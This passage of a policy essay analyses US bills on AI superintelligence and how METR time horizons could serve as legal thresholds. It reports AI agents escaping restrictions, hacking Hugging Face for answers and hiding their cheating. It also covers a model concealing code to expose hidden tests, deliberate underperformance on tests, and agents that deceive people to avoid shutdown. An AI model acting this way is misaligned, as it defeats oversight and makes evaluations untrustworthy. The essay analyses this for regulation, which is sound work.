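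Whether an agent matches humans in "most domains or tasks" depends on how an official lists the domains and which humans the agent is compared with. Suppose the list has ten domains, and the agent matches the average adult in eight, a qualified professional in five and the world's best specialist in two. Most means more than half, so the agent passes only against the average adult. If mathematics and programming are among the five domains where it matches professionals, and the official splits each into three domains, the same agent matches professionals in nine of fourteen domains and passes.

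The third characteristic is harder still to apply. The AI need only "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify its functions in ways that "could plausibly" circumvent control. Because of these hedges, hardly any test result could show that an agent lacks the characteristic. An agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions plainly meets this wording, since it could delete the line that requires approval. But the clause ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". The grammar allows those words to be read as a further requirement, which few present systems would meet, or as a description of where such an ability leads, in which case many coding agents would have the characteristic.

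The clause may also fail to cover a loss of control that has already happened. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI was running the agents in a safety exercise, and that they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide the cheating. The agents circumvented human control by acting on other computers, and neither account mentions an agent modifying its own functions.

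"Easily" is the simplest of the vague words to fix, because American gun law uses a similar one. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. The federal firearms agency judges this by factors including the time, skill, equipment and expense involved. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's rule on kits for home-made guns, one of which a novice had turned into a working pistol in about twenty minutes. A regulator could similarly test an AI system by giving a skilled team a fixed budget and seeing whether it can add the missing characteristic. This would work only if the characteristic itself had a measurable threshold, since its presence is not as obvious as whether a gun fires.

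The bill's general definition of AI, which closely follows a 2020 federal statute, leaves another gap. It covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and a system must meet this definition to count as a superintelligence. A lawyer could argue that a system that had adopted its own goals no longer meets it. A court would probably reject a reading that exempted the case Congress was worried about, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by leaving the phrase out.

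### What the definition does in the bill

No company's duties would depend on these definitions of superintelligence. The duties in S. 2938 apply to developers of "advanced" systems, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order. These developers must join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They may not release an advanced system until they comply, and violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

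The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme studies. Its staff would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Vague wording does little harm here because researchers can refine the concept as results come in, and nobody faces prison if the refined definition differs from what a developer expected.

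The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill but regrets in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that developers need not disclose anything before they start training or use a system internally. However, a company becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, and must then give the Secretary information on request. It has no duty to tell the Secretary about the run, so the Secretary would have to learn of it some other way before asking.

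The programme would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines largely by conduct. They include any "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system breaking its operators' rules, working beyond the scope they intended or altering safety constraints without authorisation. The events of July 2026 fit this description much better than they fit the definition of superintelligence. But the clause on breaking rules sets no minimum for seriousness, so it also covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

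### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, use similar language in a much harsher bill. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

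According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this bill counts a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary from earlier that month, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a looser definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An agent that equals professionals in five domains out of ten might meet the summary's definition but fall outside the bill's.

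A system has to meet only one of the two descriptions, which closes a gap in S. 2938. That bill would miss a system that is dangerously good at hacking and biology but poor at most other work. The second description would cover such a system if those skills were enough to disempower humanity. Nobody can test for that outcome directly, so evaluators would have to test component skills and then debate whether they would be enough together.

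Most of the bill's practical effect would come from its additional ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and that the ban on deployment includes internal use. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

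This bill requires only one of six characteristics, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal require three together. The coding agent arguably modifies its own functions whenever it rewrites its notes or builds itself a new tool. On that reading, a bank that uses it to maintain payment software would possess a banned system, even if the agent is poor at everything else.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would cover the leading companies' present models. It quotes the sponsors' press release, which states that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research, and concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly". "Automate" has no such qualifier, but it is also ambiguous.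 A model that writes the code for experiments automates one step of research. If the bill means the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, the companies have a much better defence.

The bill's temporary pause has a clearer threshold, since it would stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The EU uses the same figure only to presume that a model needs additional safety measures. The condition for ending the pause is vaguer, since a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to be fully staffed and have set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

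In November 2026, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Reason notes that this would need new drafting, because the current bill uses the term once and never defines it.

### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has announced a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. No introduced text appears to be public. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

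Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others. Shutdown controls are software, so an inspector can compare the versions before and after a change and check the logs to see what altered them. A model's "core objectives" are not written down in a form that an inspector could compare. Its instructions are in a file, but its tendencies come from its weights, and a small change to the weights may or may not alter its objectives. The summary also does not specify how many rounds of improvement count as recursive self-improvement, or whether a model still acts on its own if an engineer approves each round.

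Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed in a statement they signed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. They did not specify whether a person must approve each change or could approve a year of automated research in advance.

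Khanna's proposed criminal penalties would be easier to enforce than the ban itself. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A court can establish who switched off a log, and the agency's records would show whether it had authorised a system.

Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to another bill in June 2026, would set criteria that are even harder for an inspector to check. It would widen a definition of AI to include a process that "may possess" certain properties. One is an indicator of self-awareness, such as the capacity to keep and use an internal model of itself over time. An agent with a file describing its own tools might qualify. The amendment also mentions "self referencing consciousness", for which no accepted test exists.

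### Bills that go by the size of the company

A bipartisan House proposal would avoid most of these questions by regulating developers according to their size. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes it as an attempt to create national standards. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

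In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said it concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to suspend dangerous models. It would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

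Revenue is measured in dollars, accountants already check it, and a company knows its own revenue before it trains a model. A developer would also lose a great deal by keeping its revenue low to avoid regulation. For duties that concern research on successor models, a company-level trigger has an advantage over testing the model, because no test of the model shows what its users do with it.

A company's size is only loosely related to how dangerous its AI systems are. A start-up with little revenue could train a strong model by distillation, or download one whose weights are public and remove its safeguards. A large company that sells many harmless products would meet the same size test as one building autonomous researchers. Congress may accept those errors for audits and incident reports, which cost a large company relatively little. They are harder to accept in a ban, because few people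 would say that the same system should be legal at a small company and criminal at a large one.

### Fair notice

Vague wording can make a law that carries prison terms unconstitutional. Under the "void for vagueness" doctrine, which American courts derive from the guarantee of due process, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties and business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what they mean. It added that a law is less likely to be too vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

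*Johnson v. United States* (2015) may be the most relevant precedent for the Sanders–Casar bill. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and decide whether that version was risky enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down but accepted that juries can judge the risk of what a defendant actually did.

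A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence has the same weakness, because a jury would have to predict what would lead to a technology that does not exist. The six listed characteristics are less vulnerable because they concern what the defendant's own system can do. But a jury would still have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly", and different juries could choose different amounts.

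This vagueness could be a bigger problem because the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason objects to. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An engineer who runs a model knowing that it might "greatly accelerate" research could be reckless, even though nobody could have told the engineer beforehand how much acceleration the bill prohibits.

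A defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers usually cannot challenge it for being unclear as applied to others. These arguments would therefore give little help to someone who deliberately built a system to overthrow the government, but a company with an ordinary coding agent would have a strong case.

### Who can change the definition

After *Loper Bright*, a Department of Artificial Intelligence would need express statutory authority to settle the meaning of "greatly accelerate", because publishing guidance would not be enough.

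Congress can let an agency decide what a law covers, even where violations can lead to prison. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can add drugs to the list of controlled substances. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a power to do this temporarily and at short notice, because Congress had set criteria for using it. An AI statute could similarly ban systems with any ability on a published list and require the responsible department to set a test and a pass mark for each ability. Developers would then have fair notice of what is banned, and the department could revise the list without waiting for Congress.

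Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more cautious. It lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" to replace the 10^26 figure, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like any other bill, the resolution must pass both chambers and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the Secretary can only recommend a change.

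The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold unless lawmakers object, whereas only Congress could change the American one. The American approach would prevent an official from quietly raising the threshold to benefit a few companies or lowering it to cover thousands. But compute figures go out of date within a few years, and Congress has not yet passed any of these bills. The Secretary could also recommend a better definition of superintelligence in the yearly oversight report, but could not adopt it.

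### The case for broad wording

Drafters have good reasons to prefer words to numbers. A developer can trim a training run to stay just under 10^26 operations, but would have more trouble persuading a jury that a system that ran a business alone for a month was not autonomous. Broad wording can also last longer, because human ability changes slowly. The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" describes roughly the same level of ability from one decade to the next, whereas the level that corresponds to a compute figure, or to the EU's relative test, keeps shifting.

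Drug law again provides a precedent, this time for a vague definition. In the 1980s, chemists evaded the list of controlled drugs by slightly altering the molecules. Congress responded in 1986 by covering substances "substantially similar" to certain listed ones. The phrase is vague, but the law has survived. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said that requiring prosecutors to prove a defendant's knowledge reduced the concern about vagueness.

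The AI bills also lack the reference point that drug law provides. A chemist can check whether a new substance is covered by comparing it with a particular listed drug, but developers have no existing superintelligence to compare their systems with. Broad wording may not be harder to evade, since a company with good lawyers can exploit the uncertainty while a more cautious one abandons work that Congress never meant to stop. A statute could supply a reference point by naming an existing model and a set of tasks, and covering any system that performs at least as well on them. It would lose some breadth, because developers could aim to score just below the reference model.

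Other members of Congress want to develop the measurements before they write the ban. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If NIST and developers agreed on a measure, a later Congress could set a threshold in those units and expressly authorize an agency to adjust it.

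## Task length as a test of autonomy and long-term planning

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill describes AI that can work for "long stretches of time" but gives no unit. The evaluation organisation METR has developed a measure that could supply one, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs.

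### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 4 hours and another takes 9, METR records 6. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

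METR then connects the model to a harness, tries out the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model about six times on every task in the main set. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 8 to 16. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

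To find the 80 per cent horizon, set *p* to 0.8. The formula then requires *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*) to equal about 1.39. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7, log₂(*h* / *t*) is 1.98, so the task has to be almost two halvings shorter than 8 hours. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about 2 hours. (METR's own version of the formula uses natural logarithms, which turn the same slope into 1.01.)

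If a statute covered models with "a time horizon of 8 hours" but omitted the success rate, it could reasonably be read in two ways that differ by a factor of four. At a 99 per cent success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of about 5 minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

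The gap between a model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can be much wider than fourfold. In METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the same period, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon, at 32 minutes. Of the two models, only Claude Opus 4.5 would have been covered by a law with a cut-off of 4 hours at 50 per cent, and only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by one with a cut-off of 30 minutes at 80 per cent.

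### What task length leaves out

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one pass where a person would write it in stages.

The measure is more closely connected to planning because METR excludes work that someone could easily split up. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Even so, a task may take a person eight hours because it requires a long chain of decisions, or because it requires a lot of reading that a model has already absorbed in training. A good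 score is not enough to tell which of these the model can handle.

Counting an agent's steps would not solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but all that mattered were the only two changes it made in the outside world: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The study also notes that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so a law that counted steps would treat a clumsy agent as more autonomous than a competent one. Measuring how long the task takes a human avoids this error because that time doesn't depend on how the agent does the task.

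A regulator also cannot use the curve to decide how often someone should check on a running agent. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life. He later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that METR's results cannot establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent decline even if the rate within each task stayed constant. To set the intervals between checks, a regulator would need records of when agents go wrong during a run.

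### From under an hour to a working week

METR's researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), testing 13 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then available, had a 50 per cent horizon of a little under an hour, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. Horizons for 80 per cent success were roughly five times shorter.

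The models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. A month later it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end is so high because the model succeeded on many of the longest tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May, METR noted on its chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

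METR's next update, in November 2026, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be well above the level at which METR had stopped trusting the old task set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the METR researchers behind the update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

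At that speed, the time horizon of leading models would grow from 8 hours to 40 in a little over eight months, about as long as a regulator might take to consult on a rule. A fixed cut-off can still make sense if an agent with an 8-hour horizon is dangerous regardless of what other agents can do. But if lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, they would have to keep raising the cut-off.

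### How far the numbers can move

A legal cut-off needs a figure that stays roughly the same when a second competent tester repeats the work. METR's staff and outside statisticians have both checked how well the time horizon meets this condition, and found the trend much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

METR (2026) found that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, by then 11 hours 59 minutes, depended on its modelling choices. Correcting a statistical mistake had already lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and fitting a different but equally reasonable curve could lower them by up to another 35 per cent. Dropping the 15 per cent of tasks that are public cut the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, so whether an 8-hour threshold covered the model would have depended on those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the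 high scores on the public tasks were genuine, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

In one of METR's checks, the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered model was strictly better than the real one. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve so that it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. A developer could therefore bring a model below a 10-hour legal threshold by making it more reliable at trivial work. This would not work with a threshold based on the 80 per cent horizon, which nearly doubled with the altered data.

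The curve can also fit badly near the cut-off. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but received a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. By the essay's count, only 14 tasks fell in the range that decided such comparisons, and a company that knew which subjects they covered could train for them. A regulator could reduce this problem by putting most of its tasks close to the legal threshold, whereas METR spreads its tasks over the whole range because it wants to chart progress over many years.

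The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within about three times the true length of a task, and that 80 per cent of expert estimates fall within four times. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change how fast they improve. That stability helps forecasters but is of little use to a court, which has to decide about a single model.

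A threshold of several hours would be more stable than one below about half an hour. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Two models of nearly equal ability could therefore have horizons of 5 and 25 minutes. Several of the 80 per cent horizons that METR reported in 2025 are in this range. Above it, difficulty increases more regularly with each doubling of human time.

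### A test in one sentence

A statutory test based on task length could read as follows, with NIST as the tester:

> This Part applies to a model if the Institute finds, with at least 90 per cent confidence, that the model completes 8-hour tasks from the Institute's task set at least half the time, using the tools listed in Schedule 1 and spending no more than $500 on each attempt.

| What the law must fix | Choice in the draft | What could happen if the law left it open |
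|---|---|---|
| Task set | The Institute's own | Claude Opus 4.6 gets 12 hours with METR's public tasks and 7 without them |
| Success rate | Half | The horizon changes fourfold or more |
| Tools | Schedule 1 | A model without web access fails tasks it could otherwise do |
| Spending per attempt | $500 | A larger budget turns some failures into successes |
| Tester | The Institute | A developer chooses the set-up that gives the answer it wants |
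| Uncertainty | 90 per cent confidence | One side cites 6 hours and the other cites 98 |

The draft still leaves hard choices to the Institute. Developers can train on the tasks if it publishes them, but if it keeps them secret, a developer cannot run the test before deciding whether to build or release a model. A company facing penalties could then reasonably complain that it had no way to know whether the law applied. Publishing a sample and keeping the rest secret, as METR does, would give developers a rough idea of how their models would score. The Institute would also need to specify whose working time determines a task's length. METR uses professionals who are new to each project, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knew the code might finish one of METR's 8-hour tasks in much less time.

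The benefit of spending more on repeated attempts depends on whether a model that succeeds half the time has an even chance on every task or reliably solves some and fails others. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed group, one attempt per task gives an overall success rate of 50 per cent. With three attempts, and someone who can recognise a correct answer, it would solve seven in eight of the mixed tasks and about 63 per cent overall. Three attempts would have given 88 per cent if every attempt at every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, but extra attempts do not help with tasks the model always fails.

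A law would also change what developers want from a test. Most companies now like to advertise high scores, so they help evaluators with elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. When OpenAI had METR test GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, for instance, it provided a guide to its own harness, the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. If a high score triggered a licence requirement, a developer would benefit from a poor harness, a small budget or a model trained to do badly on tests. The model itself may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Testers would need a legal right to the kind of access that OpenAI gave voluntarily.

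A licensing office would also need independence and enough staff to evaluate every release, whereas a voluntary organisation such as METR can skip some. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published about the model. An evaluation involves roughly a thousand runs and normally takes at least one to two weeks, including time to repair broken tasks. By May 2026, METR had not published time horizons for several prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

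The draft sentence also leaves open how to count runs in which the model cheats. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task the model concealed code in its practice submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how these runs were counted. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 eight-hour tasks without cheating, cheats on 25 and fails 40. Its success rate is 35 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 47 per cent if the tester discards those runs.

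Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a benchmark, but in a law it would put a model below the threshold because it breaks rules. Many lawmakers would see more reason to regulate such a model than an honest one. A statute could avoid this by covering any model that cheats above a certain rate, or by having the tester repair each task and run it again.

How a rule should treat uncertainty depends on the consequences of being covered. With its original interval of 6 to 98 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would fall outside the draft test, since the Institute could not be confident that the true figure was above 8. A rule based on the central estimate would cover it. A more cautious rule would cover any model unless the Institute was confident that its horizon was below 8 hours. That would suit a duty to report, which burdens a developer little if the test is wrong, while a criminal ban would call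 for something closer to the draft. The choice makes a large difference in practice, because at the November rate of improvement it takes more than fourteen months to get from 6 hours to 98.

### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to mark, unlike most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

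Outside software, the time a task takes people is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on using an ordinary computer as an office worker would. About 76 per cent of the tasks that take people longest were hard for agents, but so were 44 per cent of the tasks people found easy. Only 11 per cent of those easy tasks were also easy for agents, because seeing and clicking on the right things is a challenge even in a short task. A horizon calculated from such tasks would conflate an agent's ability to sustain long work with its ability to see and click accurately.

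METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff did not consider a single one useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

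OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform on its researchers' own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. On these figures, the agents' 50 per cent horizon was probably around two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. An 8-hour threshold would therefore cover the company's agents if they were tested on METR's tasks, but not if they were tested on OpenAI researchers' own work.

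The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent. He estimates that the leading models of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He converted his METR-style figures from Epoch AI's general capability index, so METR did not measure them directly, and part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed as written. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a legislator could not treat a horizon on one task set as a general property of the model.

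The focus of METR's task set on software may matter less for a legal trigger than for a forecast of how many jobs AI will take. Carrying out cyberattacks and copying itself to other computers are software tasks for an AI, and METR's set is a fair sample of the skills involved. A law aimed at agents that manipulate people or run companies would need a different set of tasks, with its own human completion times and cut-off.

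### Banning long-term planning agents

All of these tests require a finished model and an evaluator who can trust the result. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that for the most dangerous systems neither condition can be met safely. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which they defined as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period.

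The argument starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead has a reason to stop them, for example by deceiving them or taking control of the computers that issue the reward. The same reasoning applies to other goals, since people who can switch an agent off can prevent it from achieving almost anything. Testing does not solve the problem, because a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, and a capable agent may notice when a test offers no such opportunity and behave well until it gets one.

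They therefore proposed that governments should not permit anyone to build a sufficiently capable agent of this kind. Regulators would list dangerous capabilities, estimate the resources needed to build a planning agent that might have them, and treat any planning agent built with those resources as dangerous. They would judge a system by what it could do given the resources used to build it, rather than by what it has done. Developers would have to report on these resources, including large pre-trained models that someone could turn into planning agents. As with the EU's compute threshold, the rule could apply before training starts.

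The proposal's use of the word "designed" is a problem. Many current agents are language models that developers first trained to predict text and then rewarded for completing tasks. Their long plans come partly from the harness, the software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. A developer could argue that it designed a system to finish individual tasks and that the customer supplied the long-term goal.

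A regulator might look for planning in the training method. In reinforcement learning, developers often set a discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost nothing. With a factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37 per cent. An inspector could read the factor in the training code. But a step may be a single keystroke or an instruction to another agent to spend a week on a project, so the law would have to specify which. A system trained over short periods may also learn planning habits that carry over to longer ones.

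Estimating the resources is just as difficult. Nobody has built a system known to meet the definition of dangerous, so regulators would have no example to work back from. They could choose a low figure to be safe, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so they would soon have to lower the figure again.

More seriously, the scheme offers little room to exempt systems that it covers needlessly. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold can submit test results to show that its model is an exception. If tests cannot establish that a planning agent is safe, no test results could justify exempting one. A developer could still show that its system is not a planning agent, which makes the disputed definition even more important. The scheme's proponents would presumably accept this drawback, since they regard a single miss as a possible catastrophe.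 In terms of the earlier example with two cut-offs, they set *m*, the number of needless restrictions that are as bad as one miss, extremely high. People who think such agents are unlikely to seek control, or who expect great benefits from AI that can manage a project for months, will set *m* lower.

Experience since 2024 bears only indirectly on the claim about testing. METR found misconduct when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, so tests can find bad behaviour in present agents. But the proposal concerns agents capable enough to hide misconduct, and an evaluator who finds none cannot tell whether there was none or the agent concealed it.

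### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role and treat it as a design choice separate from ability. On this view, a time horizon can help someone choose a system's level of autonomy, but it does not measure autonomy.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit evidence about an agent's abilities and the setting in which it will work, and the certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may run. The same model could get a high level for sorting photographs and a low one for making payments. Somebody could change the setting after the certificate is issued, a weakness shared by any law about permission. But software that works with other agents could at least check the certificate and refuse to deal with an agent running above its level.

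Other published scales also grade autonomy separately from general ability, though they measure different things.

| Scale | What the levels describe | Top level | Where a coding agent would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | The user's role | The user only observes | Depends on the approval settings |
| Google DeepMind researchers, 2023 | The AI's role in the work | The AI acts as an independent agent | Depends on how people use it |
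| Hugging Face researchers, 2025 | The model's control over what the program does next | The model writes and runs new code | At or near the top |

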